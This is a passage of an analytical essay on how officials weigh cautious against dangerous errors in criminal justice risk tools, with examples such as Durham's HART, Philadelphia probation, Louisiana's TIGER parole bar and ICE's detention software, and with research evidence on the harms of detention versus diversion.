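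### Aiming at the wrong ratio

Berk, Sherman and colleagues used weighted draws in Philadelphia, where the probation department had put the cost ratio at about ten. They found no exact link between the size of the draws and the resulting errors, so they adjusted the draws by trial and error. They stopped at a forest that made 1,764 cautious errors and 185 dangerous ones, a ratio of 9.5, which they judged very close to the target.

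Seed objected that making ten times as many errors of one kind is not the same as treating the other kind as ten times as bad. With the department's cost ratio of ten, he argued, the forest should flag anyone whose risk is above 9.09 per cent. Of the 1,901 people it flagged, 137 were later charged with murder or attempted murder, so their average risk was about 7 per cent, below that threshold.

He then added up the errors, counting a cautious error as 1 and a dangerous error as 10. The forest scored 1,764 + 10 × 185 = 3,614. The regression that had flagged only two people did better, with 3,211. Flagging nobody would have scored 3,220.

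Seed's arithmetic is right, but he wrongly took a false alarm to mean keeping someone in prison needlessly. In Philadelphia it meant closer supervision and extra services, which makes a high cost ratio easier to defend. Seed also suggested that ten might be too low. By his estimate the forest broke even at a ratio of about 15 and cut total costs by 38 per cent at 100. But the department had specified ten, and the forest's predictions implied that a missed murder was at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Officials who approve a cost ratio should be told whether it compares how bad the two errors are or how many of each the tool makes, because the two can lead to quite different cut-offs.

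Aiming at error counts doesn't always go wrong. In Berk and Kuchibhotla's test on White defendants, 15 per cent of the people flagged for violence were later arrested for it. A cost ratio of eight implies a cut-off of 11 per cent, so the average flagged person was at least risky enough to flag. Anyone can quickly run this check on a published error table.

### When there are three forecasts

HART had three labels, so it could make six kinds of error, and one ratio cannot describe them all. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019) says that the terms "false positive" and "false negative" make no sense with more than two outcomes. Durham's terms "cautious" and "dangerous" still work because its outcomes are ordered from bad to good, but someone has to decide how much weight each error gets. The weights in this table are invented.

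| Forecast | Serious offence follows | Only lesser offences follow | No offence follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Moderate | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The rule, which a set of lecture slides titled *Advanced Machine Learning* states in general form, is to choose the label with the smallest expected cost. Take a suspect with a 15 per cent chance of a serious offence, a 35 per cent chance of only lesser offences and a 50 per cent chance of none. The expected costs are:

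- Low: 0.15 × 10 + 0.35 × 2 = 2.20
- Moderate: 0.15 × 5 + 0.50 × 1 = 1.25
- High: 0.35 × 1 + 0.50 × 2 = 1.35

The best label is moderate, although the most likely outcome is no offence. If the penalty for labelling a serious offender moderate rises from 5 to 6, the expected penalty for the moderate label becomes 1.40, and the best label is high. In Durham, that would have excluded a suspect who might have got a place on Checkpoint, with no change in the evidence about them.

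Weighted draws can't reproduce a table like this one because they attach only one weight to each outcome. They can make serious offenders count for more, but they can't make it worse to label a serious offender low than to label them moderate. If Barnes weighted HART as he and his colleagues had weighted the Philadelphia forest, the force had no direct way to give extra weight to the error it feared most. That error was still rare in the 2013 test, probably because serious offenders tend to have long police records.

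### Durham's "cost ratios"

The section on cost ratios in Urwin's thesis actually reports realised error ratios. She divides all the cautious errors by all the dangerous ones and gets 1.94 for the data used to build HART and 2.26 for the 2013 test. (Her discussion gives the second figure as 2.56, which seems to be a slip, since the counts give 2.26.) The trees and their weighting were the same both times, so the rise came from a different mix of arrests.

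But her table also shows that the ratio of cautious to dangerous errors fell from 2.80 to 2.18 for serious offences alone. This means HART made relatively more dangerous errors in 2013 than its designers had estimated on the forecast that mattered most for public safety.

The overall figure of 2.26 is a poor guide to leniency. About half of the dangerous errors included in it, 865 of 1,699, were low forecasts for people who went on to commit only lesser offences. These errors are classed as dangerous because the forecast was too low, but they kept people out of Checkpoint.

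Nobody seems to have published the cost ratio that the designers chose. Urwin says that the organisation decides the cost ratios, but she gives no design value. *Forecasting General Offending in Durham*, a set of slides about the model, includes the line "Not All Errors Are Equally Bad" but no number. The University of Cambridge feature mentions only that the designers consulted the police. Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, wrote a checklist in which they ask other forces to consider how they would justify a precautionary approach to false negatives. That justification is hard to give, or to check, without the ratio.

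We can't work out the weighting from the published tables either. If HART had sorted people strictly by risk, the risk at the cut-off for a high forecast would lie between the average risks of the groups above and below it. In the data used to build the model, a serious offence followed 48.5 per cent of high forecasts and 3.7 per cent of the others. Any cut-off between those two figures would fit, so Durham could have treated one missed serious offender as equal to anywhere from one to 26 cautious errors.

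## Who has chosen the weighting in practice?

Durham never published its cost ratio, but in many places nobody has written one down. Officials set a quota of people to divert, or remove an option from a menu, and either decision creates a weighting, whether or not anyone intended it.

We can often work out roughly what weighting officials' decisions imply by running the cut-off formula backwards. If refusing leniency prevents the harm, officials who refuse it to someone with a risk of p are treating a dangerous error as at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as a cautious one. Refusing people with a 25 per cent risk implies a ratio of at least 3, and refusing people with a 5 per cent risk implies a ratio of at least 19.

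### A number from the probation department

Philadelphia's probation department comes closest to choosing a ratio the way the textbooks recommend. It set the ratio of about ten for the murder forecast. Barnes and Jordan Hyatt later built the department's everyday model, described in their 2012 report. The model sorted people starting probation into three groups much like HART's, and the department used the groups to decide how closely to supervise each person. Barnes and Hyatt again treated the balance between the errors as the department's decision.

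Choosing the weighting was fairly easy because a wrong "high" label only meant closer supervision, but staffing limits the choice. If a ratio of ten to one produces twice as many high-risk cases as the officers can handle, the department will have to settle for a lower ratio, even though its staff consider murder just as serious as before.

Berk, Barnes and Susan Sorenson then applied the method to a higher-stakes decision, the release of people charged with domestic violence at arraignment, the first court hearing. In a study published in 2016, they used more than 28,000 past cases and weighted the errors so that the model would forecast no further domestic violence arrest only when the evidence was very strong. That forecast was right about 90 per cent of the time. Under existing practice, about 20 per cent of the people released were arrested again for domestic violence within two years.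 They estimated that magistrates might prevent more than 2,000 arrests over two years by releasing only people with this forecast.

That estimate counts only the benefit. If 20 per cent of all defendants would be arrested again, and 10 per cent of those with good forecasts, the model would have to give good forecasts to more than three quarters of defendants before most of those held were people who would have been arrested again. A model set to require strong evidence of safety probably gives fewer. These defendants were also awaiting trial, so there is no particular reason to apply to them a ratio that suited a probation department.

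### A shared score and a local grid

The developers of the Public Safety Assessment fixed its score, but they share the choice of weighting with the places that use it. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) describes how the Arnold Foundation gave each of the nine facts points according to how strongly that fact was related to an outcome in a dataset of 1.5 million cases. Each of the three forecasts (missed court, new arrest and new violent arrest) uses between four and seven of the facts.

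The foundation's published reasons are mostly about which facts to use. It wanted neutral information that left out race, ethnicity and geography. That aim doesn't help decide how many safe people a court should hold to prevent one crime.

The foundation left that question to the localities, except for the violence flag, whose cut-off the developers set at four points out of a possible seven. A county can decide how much weight the flag carries in its grid, but it can't change the cut-off.

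The rest of the weighting depends on the grid that turns scores into recommendations. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants with a certain pair of scores are arrested again before trial. One county's grid recommends releasing them with weekly check-ins, and another county's grid recommends detaining them. The second county is acting as though a new arrest is at least 2.3 times as bad as detaining someone who would not have been arrested again, and the first as though it is less bad than that. Both use the same tool and can truthfully say it is validated, because validation tests the score, not the grid. The people who draw up the grid, usually a committee of local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and jail or pretrial staff, may never discuss a ratio. They may instead talk about how many people the jail can hold or how many check-ins the county can pay for.

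Localities also choose which tool to use. Faddoul and colleagues report that 42 of the 46 California counties with pretrial services already used one by 2015. The two most common came from Ohio and Virginia, each used in more than a third of the counties, and seven counties used a mixture that included the Public Safety Assessment and a commercial product. A defendant's odds of a favourable recommendation could therefore differ between counties because of the score or the grid, and the grid is much harder to find out about.

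Faddoul and colleagues propose a different design, the Handoff Tree, which attaches an error rate to every prediction. When the uncertainty is too high, it makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to the judge. I think this exposes the weighting more than it avoids it, since someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. But the error rate can show a judge that most people with a given label would have stayed out of trouble, which a score of five out of six doesn't convey.

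### A quota in Virginia

Virginia's legislature started from the number of people it wanted to divert. In 1994 it abolished parole and lengthened violent offenders' prison terms, which would fill the prisons. It asked a new sentencing commission to find out whether a risk tool could pick out 25 per cent of nonviolent property and drug offenders for punishments other than prison. The state said publicly that it wanted the beds for violent offenders.

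The commission turned this aim into a points threshold. It scored past offenders on its worksheet and recommended alternatives to prison for those with 35 points or fewer. In 2003 the legislature asked whether the tool could safely recommend alternatives for more people. In July 2004 the commission raised the threshold to 38, which changed the recommendation for offenders with 36 to 38 points from prison to an alternative.

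A quota doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. If the state diverts the safest quarter of a group, the riskiest person diverted might have a 10 or 25 per cent risk, depending on who came before the courts.

| Risk of the last person admitted | Cost ratio that this implies |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 40% | 1.5 |

So the same quota could reflect extreme caution in one year and an almost equal weighting of the two errors in another. A fixed threshold of 35 points instead holds the risk roughly steady while the share of people diverted changes. Virginia used a quota to find its threshold and then kept the threshold, which was probably the better choice.

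Still, legislators can debate a quota of "a quarter of nonviolent offenders" without any statistics, and voters can check later whether it was met, which is not true of most of the other choices here. The sentencing guidelines also already recommended prison or jail for everyone the tool assessed, so on paper it could only move people towards leniency, though judges may not have followed its advice.

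### Louisiana turns a category into a bar

Louisiana used an existing boundary that its designers had drawn for another purpose. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed its tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with a $1.75 million federal grant. According to a 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, the tool was supposed to help prison staff decide what classes or counselling someone needed. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said that the people at highest risk were meant to get the most help.

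The parole process began to use the scores in 2018, as one consideration among several. A low score could help a prisoner a lot, and LSU credits one with helping to free Theortric Givens after 44 years in Angola prison. A moderate score did not rule out parole. In 2024 the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August that year. For most people already in prison, it made a low TIGER score a condition of getting a hearing. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, though some of them were not eligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to exclude so many people automatically.

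This changed the weighting without changing the tool. When "moderate" meant more counselling, a prisoner whose risk was overestimated spent some extra hours in a classroom and may have benefited. Now the same error can keep someone in prison for years longer. A boundary that was sensible for assigning classes isn't necessarily sensible for parole, and the legislature doesn't seem to have considered where the boundary for parole should be.

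Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges when he got a letter cancelling his parole hearing because his risk score was moderate. Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021, when the board could still ask him whether the tool might be wrong. He said it was, his warden spoke up for him, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober and driving a truck. One case can't show how many moderate-risk prisoners would do as well, but the bar removed their chance to dispute their scores before the board. Alexander can't lower his score either, because most of it depends on past events, such as his age at first arrest and earlier parole violations.

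Lawmakers gave reasons for the law but not for the cut-off. Patrick McMath, the senator who wrote the bill, said that hopeless applications were crowding out deserving ones, but ProPublica found that the number of cases before the board had fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls the reforms "a deliberate policy choice by lawmakers" that puts public safety and the trust of victims first. This shows which error the state considers worse, but not how much more weight it gives that error.

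The effect of the TIGER score is hard to separate from the other changes. The same package required the board to be unanimous, and Governor Jeff Landry, who had campaigned against early release, appointed five of its seven members. ProPublica reported that paroles fell from 32 a month in 2023 to about six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. But the board's chart shows 71 paroles in all of 2024, also about six a month. If the two sources count the same thing, most of the fall came before August, and the new board members probably explain more of it than TIGER does.

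The cancelled hearings are further evidence of this. The board cancelled at least 70 between August and mid-December because of the prisoner's score. It granted parole in 21 per cent of its decisions in 2024, and at that rate about 15 of the 70 prisoners would have got parole. That estimate excludes prisoners who never got a hearing date, and the long-run effect will be larger. In 2025 the board granted parole to 114 people and denied it to 277.

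The board attributes part of the decline to a rise in the share of prisoners who are violent offenders, from about 43 per cent in 2012 to more than 55 per cent in 2025. That rise took 13 years, so it can't explain a collapse within a single year.

The board also reports that about 23 per cent of the people it released returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that for everyone released. The lower rate is unsurprising, since the board was choosing the people it thought safest. But many of the prisoners whom the score now excludes will leave anyway, because state law gives them a release date in return for good behaviour. Refusing them parole therefore only delays the risk, which makes the exclusion harder to justify than a simple comparison of the two errors would suggest. The board has started to review these prisoners' risk information to set conditions for their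 supervision.

Legal scholars told ProPublica that the law might be unconstitutional, because the US Constitution forbids laws that increase a sentence after the crime. In its 2025 report, the board still lists the risk threshold among the conditions for a hearing. It predicts that more prisoners will ask for a commutation instead, which needs four board votes and the governor's agreement.

The state has made at least one exception, a separate parole panel that now hears prisoners who face deportation. According to ProPublica, they must have a federal deportation notice and no conviction for a sex offence or for a violent crime with a sentence of more than ten years. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, said this kind of parole is fundamentally different from the kind that requires someone to be ready for life in the community. The state apparently accepts more risk when the person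 will live in another country.

### A tool with no option to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) went further than Louisiana. Since about 2013 its officers had used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when arresting people for immigration violations. It rated each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommended that the officer detain them, release them or refer the case to a supervisor. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the program the year before so that it no longer recommended release for anyone.

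Officers could still see when somebody was rated a low risk on both counts, but the recommendation took no account of it. Any cost ratio, however large, would release people whose risk was low enough. A ratio of 1,000, for example, would release people whose risk was below one in a thousand. A program that never recommends release therefore gives no weight to wrongful detention.

Officers could depart from the recommendation, and in principle the change left their legal powers intact. But in New York they almost stopped releasing people rated low risk. The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained ICE's data for the area and found that about 47 per cent of this group had been released between 2013 and June 2017, and 3 per cent between then and September 2019. ICE was under orders from a new president to detain more people, so the software was not the only cause. It may have mattered mainly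 because it showed officers what their managers now expected.

The Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued in 2020, arguing that the New York office had adopted a policy of releasing nobody when the law required it to consider each person. That March a federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, agreed that they were likely to win and ordered the office to go back to individual decisions. He ruled against the office because it was not making real decisions, so the ruling gives little guidance about how cautious an agency may be when it does make them. ICE could have defended a severe cut-off for release much more easily than having no option to release.

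### England and Wales: a list of offences, and AI for the paperwork

Probation officers in England and Wales have long used risk scores. Their main assessment, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), combines an officer's judgement with several formulas, one of which estimates the chance that someone will commit a serious violent or sexual offence within two years. Between 2014 and 2021, private companies supervised lower-risk offenders, and anyone who scored 6.9 per cent or more on that formula went to the public probation service instead. That cut-off implies that missing someone who would commit such an offence is about 13.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who would not, although it only affected who supervised them.

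The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* describes a tool that uses a prisoner's age and earlier behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents they will be involved in over the next year. Every prison has had the tool since 2019. Staff use it to decide whom to support or watch, and the ministry has said in a press release that such predictions inform decisions to put dangerous prisoners under tighter supervision.

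Neither score determines who leaves prison early. Under the Sentencing Act 2026, most people on an ordinary fixed-term sentence leave after a third of it, and those convicted of certain more serious violent and sexual offences leave after half. The releases run in phases from October 2026 to June 2027, according to *Sentencing Act 2026* (Julius, 2026), a guide for charities that work with offenders. Home detention curfew stopped taking new people at the start of September. Risk assessment affects supervision after release. Officers stop actively supervising most people for the final third of the sentence, but continue to supervise those whom probation considers most likely to reoffend.

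A list of offences also sorts people by risk, with the offence as the only predictor. It makes both kinds of error, keeping in some people who would have been safe to release and letting out some who are not, and nobody has estimated how many there are of either. Ministers changed the list at short notice. The scheme was due to begin in September, but the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, ordered a review, and the government delayed the start by a month and narrowed eligibility (Neilson, *Early release and the progression model*). On 30 August the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) that unlawful killing and historic child sex offences would also be excluded.

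The National's headline *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026), from 14 October, most likely refers to Justice Transcribe, which records meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise and writes up the notes. Official accounts of the government's AI do not describe a tool that chooses which prisoners to release, though the headline could easily be read that way. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, published a case study estimating that Justice Transcribe would save 450,000 staff hours a year, as Scottish Legal News reported in *England* on the same day. The tool is connected to early release because probation staff have more work when more people leave prison.

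Other AI tools handle the records that determine a release date. The UK government's *Prisons and probation* lists software that extracts information from the emails courts use to send warrants, and that links records about the same prisoner. A separate digital service calculates release dates under the new Act. These tools are meant to prevent "releases in error", which here means releasing someone on the wrong day because of a clerical mistake, not a wrong forecast. In April 2026 the government promised up to £82 million to replace paper systems and reduce such mistakes, according to its *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors*.

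The AI handles records and does not score people for release. It could still affect what happens to them, because its summaries go into the file an officer later uses to assess risk, and a summary could leave out a threat or invent one. That is a reason to check the notes, but nobody has used them to set a cut-off.

Officials also weigh the two errors when they decide how closely to supervise people on probation. The probation service is short of experienced staff, and the government has a programme to cut its workload, partly by supervising some people less. The National Audit Office's *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak probation service performance* warns that the government must fully understand and actively manage the risks of its plans. Supervising some people less saves officers' time but probably increases the number of dangerous people who get too little supervision,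 which may well be a reasonable trade when there are too few officers.

The government may soon face a similar choice about children. It plans to explore "preventative analytics" in youth justice by March 2027, to help caseworkers see where early support would do the most good. In June 2026 it set up an expert panel to advise on the work. Louisiana's tool also began as a way to decide who needed help.

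## Who pays when the tool is wrong?

Few of the officials who set these cut-offs seem to have asked how much harm either error does. Economists and criminologists have measured much of that harm, mostly in studies that weren't about risk tools, by comparing people who were treated leniently with similar people who were not. Their results apply to a wrongful refusal whether it came from a risk tool or a magistrate.

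### People held before trial

Courts tend to detain the defendants who look riskiest, so detained people would do worse than released people even if jail did them no harm. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing defendants assigned to different bail judges. The assignment is more or less random, and some judges detain many more people than others do, so defendants who get a strict judge are much like those who get a lenient one. If more of the strict judges' defendants are later convicted, detention is the likely reason.

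Courts convicted detained people more often, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Release cut the chance of a guilty finding by 15.6 percentage points and of a guilty plea by 12 points, according to a 2016 draft of the study quoted in International Business Times. Detained people were also less likely to have a formal job afterwards, or to receive government benefits that depend on work and tax records.

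Stevenson (2016) used the same kind of chance assignment to magistrates in Philadelphia and found a smaller effect. Shoplifting defendants were 30 percentage points more likely to stay in jail if they saw the magistrate who was strictest on shoplifting than if they saw the most lenient one, who was also the strictest on robbery. Detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 points, against an average conviction rate of 50 per cent, and nearly all of the increase came from guilty pleas.

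Prosecutors often offer people held on minor charges probation or time already served in return for a guilty plea, so pleading guilty is the fastest way home. This is true for innocent people too, and the pressure to plead is greater if they could lose a job or a flat. A bail decision that needlessly detains someone can therefore lead to a wrongful conviction, which won't appear in any table of forecasts and outcomes.

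*The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) covers 380,689 cases of misdemeanour, the less serious class of American crime, from 2008 to 2013 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. More than half of the defendants were still in jail a week after their bail hearing, although the county's bail schedule started at $500. Courts convicted 79 per cent of detained defendants and 56 per cent of those released.

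Some of that gap exists because the detained had longer records. Heaton and colleagues therefore compared people with the same bail amount and similar charges and criminal histories. A second method, based on how the timing of an arrest affects how easily someone can get bail money, gave very similar results. Detained people were 25 per cent more likely than comparable released people to be convicted, and 43 per cent more likely to be sentenced to jail. Their sentences were more than twice as long on average, a difference of nine days.

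Researchers disagree about how detention affects later crime. Heaton and colleagues found that detention in Texas prevented some offences while it lasted, but that after 18 months it had led to 30 per cent more new felony charges and 20 per cent more new misdemeanour charges. Dobbie and colleagues found no net effect. Their 2016 draft reported that detention reduced crime and missed court dates before trial, so extra crime afterwards probably cancelled out the earlier reduction. The Texas study covered only minor charges, for which jail stays are usually short and prevent little crime, and that may be why it found a worse effect.

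Smith (2022) reviewed this research and concluded that detention is a far greater threat to public safety than release. Dobbie and colleagues found the two closer to equal. But even if they were equally safe, detention would still lead to convictions, lost jobs and jail bills, with little benefit beyond better court attendance. According to Albright (2025), American local governments spend $25 billion a year on running jails, or roughly $100 a day for each person held.

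The studies based on judge lotteries describe only the defendants on whom judges disagree, not those whom every judge would hold or every judge would release. The borderline defendants they do cover are the ones whose treatment changes when a county moves a cut-off by a point, so this limitation is less of a drawback than it sounds.

After a federal lawsuit over its bail system, Harris County abruptly began releasing many more misdemeanour defendants. *The Effects of Misdemeanor Bail Reform* (Heaton, 2022) treated the change as a natural experiment and found that new prosecutions fell by 6 per cent.

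### People prosecuted instead of diverted

The best-known American study of diversion was also set in Harris County. In 1994 and 2007, the share of first-time felony defendants there who got diversion changed suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the defendants. In the study, published in 2021, Michael Mueller-Smith and Kevin Schnepel compared defendants from before and after each change. Diversion cut reoffending by about half over ten years and raised employment by about half. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel thought much of the benefit came from avoiding the stigma of a felony conviction.

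A 2023 study by Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey compared defendants in the Massachusetts county that includes Boston, where cases were assigned to prosecutors effectively at random. Some prosecutors dropped many more non-violent misdemeanour cases than others. For defendants whose cases some prosecutors would drop and others would pursue, having the case dropped roughly halved the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years. The benefit was largest for people without a record.

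The defendants in Boston benefited without a navigator or a contract. That counts against Checkpoint's original rule, which kept out people with low forecasts. Most of the people it excluded were nearly new to the police, and if the Boston result carries over to Durham, they have the most to lose from a first conviction.

### What the Checkpoint trial found

Routledge (2015), in *A Protocol and Experimental Trial*, set out the plan for Durham's own test. People with moderate forecasts who met the other conditions and agreed to take part would enter a lottery, which would send half to Checkpoint and half down the normal criminal justice route. She wanted about 800 people. Weir, Kilili and colleagues (2022), in *Checkpoint*, reported on the 521 who entered between August 2016 and March 2018. The reoffending rate was 10.3 percentage points lower in the Checkpoint group, and the risk of reoffending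 was 30 per cent lower.

That is a large effect for a four-month programme, but the trial was fairly small. If each group had about 260 people and around four in ten reoffended, the true benefit is between two and 19 percentage points, by a rough calculation.

Durham Constabulary's earlier accounts were more favourable to Checkpoint. In its prize application, which covered 356 people, the force reported that 35 per cent of the Checkpoint group had reoffended, against 48 per cent of the comparison group. Its slides, *Reducing Reoffending and Improving Life Chances* (2019), give 37 per cent against 52 per cent, and a 38 per cent lower risk of reoffending for the Checkpoint group.

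A table in the application suggests why the gap later shrank. It compares 222 controls with only 134 Checkpoint participants, labelled "treatment as delivered", although the lottery was supposed to split people evenly. It also lists 111 reoffenders among the controls, which is 50 per cent, not 48. The 134 probably exclude people who won a place but never took it up. Those people are likely to have had the most chaotic lives, so leaving them out of one group makes the programme look better than it was. Routledge had planned to count everyone in the group that the lottery gave them, whatever they did next. If Weir and colleagues followed her plan, one would expect the final figure to be smaller.

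It is unclear what the comparison group received. Routledge planned for them to go through the normal route. The prize application describes this in one place as "traditional out of court disposal" and in another as the traditional prosecution process. Kilili, in *Out of Court Disposals and Diversionary Activity*, a briefing for Durham's police and crime commissioner, calls it a traditional criminal justice sanction. Most likely, officers did whatever they would have done without Checkpoint, so some controls went to court and others got a caution or a penalty notice. The 10.3 points would then be Checkpoint's advantage over that mixture, and its advantage over prosecution alone could be larger or smaller.

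The trial still comes closest to measuring what a suspect lost through a wrong HART label, because people with the wrong label followed the same normal route as the controls. But it included nobody with a high or low forecast, so applying its result to someone whom HART wrongly called high risk assumes that they would have responded as the moderate group did.

### Weaker results elsewhere

Other English police forces have run similar trials, with less to show for them.

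| Scheme | People in the lottery | What the comparison group got | Reoffending in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, Durham | 521 | The ordinary process | 10.3 points lower |
| Devon and Cornwall | 341 | A simple caution | 3.4 points higher, within chance |
| Gateway, Hampshire | 191 | Mostly a different caution | 3.8 points lower, too few people to judge |

In Devon and Cornwall, people in the scheme spent 16 weeks with a caseworker and had their caution wiped if they finished. The comparison group got a simple caution, a formal warning with no conditions. Over two years, 23.7 per cent of the people offered the scheme reoffended, compared with 20.3 per cent of the others. Those who finished did far better than those who dropped out, 89 per cent of whom reoffended, but mostly because the two groups were different to begin with.

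The same force has since published much better figures. Spragg, who manages the team, reports in *Deferred prosecution scheme* that in a 2024 study, 19 per cent of the 336 people who completed the current programme reoffended within a year, against 40 per cent of the 47 who opted out. She notes that people who opt in may be more motivated to stop offending, so the programme may not have caused the difference. The earlier lottery is a good reason to take her caveat seriously.

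Gateway was a conditional caution for people aged 18 to 24. In *Examining the effectiveness of the Gateway conditional caution on health and well-being*, Mitchell, Booth and colleagues (2024) aimed to recruit 334 participants, mainly to measure mental well-being. They stopped recruiting early because they could not reach enough people for interviews, and they had well-being scores for only 43 after a year. Police records were easier to get. Within a year, police had charged 19 of 72 Gateway participants and 16 of 53 people in the comparison group with a less serious offence. Mitchell and colleagues were right not to run a statistical test on these numbers, because the trial was so small that it could detect only a very large effect.

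Operation Turning Point, the West Midlands scheme that inspired Checkpoint, has a mixed record. Gibbs (2021), in *Why avoiding prosecution leads to less crime*, calls it a "gamechanger". She reports that participants caused 34 per cent less harm afterwards, on a scale that weights each crime by its seriousness, and that 23 per cent more victims were satisfied than when the case went to court. She concedes that the difference in reoffending, without that weighting, was small. Weir and colleagues, who had good reason to promote the idea, describe the findings on harm and reoffending as less conclusive than those on costs and victims.

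These schemes don't consistently do better where the alternative was court than where it was a caution, even though a person who gets a caution has already avoided a conviction. Devon and Cornwall fits that pattern, but Turning Point doesn't, because its comparison group faced prosecution and reoffended only slightly more. For now, the English evidence supports a modest benefit for some schemes, with Checkpoint's 10.3 points at the high end.

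### When a refusal creates a victim

If diversion does lower reoffending, even by a few points, a tool's overly cautious errors harm victims of crime as well as suspects. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses 100 people who would have done as well on Checkpoint as the trial group did. About ten more of them will reoffend than if they had been admitted, and most of those crimes will have victims.

When refusal prevents only a share s of the harm, officials should grant leniency if p(1 + sk) is less than 1, where p is the person's risk and k is the cost ratio. Suppose 35 per cent of people reoffend after diversion and 45 per cent after refusal. Refusal then increases reoffending, and s is (35 − 45)/35, or about −0.29. With a cost ratio of 10, the left side of the inequality is negative for everybody, so no level of risk justifies a refusal. Raising the cost ratio to give victims more weight only strengthens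 the case for diversion.

The argument applies only to the people and harm that the trials measured. Most of the crimes in those trials were minor, and the ordinary process rarely leads to long custody for shoplifting. A suspect who may commit a serious assault next month is a different case, particularly if the alternative to diversion is custody. But a police force that justifies refusing diversion as a way to protect future victims needs evidence that refusals reduce the number of victims. For a scheme like Checkpoint, the best available evidence suggests that refusals increase it.

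### People wrongly let in

When a tool underestimates someone's risk and that person commits a crime, the victim is the first to be harmed. Routledge cites 2011 Home Office estimates that a home burglary costs about £5,000 and a murder more than £1.7 million. By those figures, one murder costs about as much as 340 burglaries. HART's "serious" class included both murder and threats to kill, so a single weight for missing a "serious" offence covered very different losses.

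Some of this harm would have happened without the programme. In HART's 2013 test, a serious offence followed almost 10 per cent of moderate forecasts. Checkpoint did not yet exist, and officers had charged, cautioned or released those people in the usual way. If a Checkpoint participant commits a robbery in the third month of the contract, the local paper will link it to the scheme, although the same person might otherwise have spent that month at home waiting for a court date. A fair count of the harm from leniency would include only the crimes that the ordinary process would have prevented.

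Participants can lose as well, because those who failed their contracts with Durham Constabulary became liable to prosecution for the original offence, months late. The force reported in 2019 that over 86 per cent of its 1,667 participants had completed the four months, but 298 of the 1,667 had not yet finished or were still pending. Of the 1,369 whose contracts had ended, 17 per cent had failed. Among people who came in through the original HART route, 23 per cent had failed, about half for not engaging and half for reoffending.

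Green (2020), a solicitor, argues in *Deferred prosecutions and conditional cautions are not a panacea* that some of these failures are predictable. Green describes vulnerable suspects whom police persuade to admit an offence to avoid court. They then start an addiction course they have no hope of completing and end up in court for something they deny. In a Staffordshire pilot, suspects had to pay for the courses themselves, from £45 for half a day on drugs to £1,000 for 12 sessions on non-contact sexual offences, so only those who could pay avoided prosecution. The objection about admissions applies more to conditional cautions, which require one, than to Checkpoint, which did not.

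One dangerous error can also reduce later applicants' chances of release. The standard American example is William Horton, a convicted murderer who failed to return from a weekend release in Massachusetts in 1986 and raped a woman in Maryland the following year. In 1988 the state stopped such releases for first-degree murderers, including those who would have returned on time, and George H. W. Bush's supporters used the case against the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, in that year's presidential election. Nobody chose a cost ratio for this kind of loss, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the loss depends on which error reaches the newspapers.

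### Low-risk people drawn in

A lenient programme can also take in people who would otherwise have had less intervention or none, which criminologists call net-widening. These people would not have gone to court, so although the programme is lenient compared with a court case, it leaves them with appointments to keep and conditions they could break.

Gateway shows how this can happen. Of the 81 people who got the usual process, 76 received a different caution. The most common conditions were paying compensation and attending a course on drugs or on the effects of crime on victims. The Gateway group had two workshops and 16 weeks with a navigator, typically 19 contacts and about ten hours in all. For most of them, this replaced a smaller obligation, though many may have been glad of the help. Police referred six people back to the original investigator for reoffending during the caution. In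 Devon and Cornwall, 15 of the 169 people offered the programme turned it down at once and took the caution.

Routledge wanted to keep low-risk people out of Checkpoint partly because, on Durham's figures, 75 per cent of them would never reoffend. The scheme's second route weakened that safeguard by letting in first-time offenders. By March 2019, 602 people on that route had reached the end of their contracts and 68 had failed. For any of the 68 who would otherwise have got a caution, the lenient option led to the threat of court. The force's figures don't show how many people were in that position.

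Net-widening is easy to miss because it makes a scheme's results look better. It brings in people who were unlikely to reoffend anyway, so the reoffending rate falls and the completion rate rises. The only way to detect it is to estimate what would have happened to the same people without the scheme, which is why the comparison group matters.

### One error has a name and a date

A crime by someone on release produces a victim, a police report and a file with an official's signature on it. A needless refusal produces nothing of the kind. The person sits in a cell or goes through the courts, and no one can point to the crime they didn't commit. (This is also why researchers can't simply count such errors.)

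Heaton and colleagues write that American judges and magistrates face political trouble if they release someone who then commits a violent crime, but little or none if they set bail that a harmless person can't afford. Bail hearings in Harris County, held by video link, sometimes lasted about a minute, and the defendant almost never had a lawyer there to explain what a week in jail would do to them.

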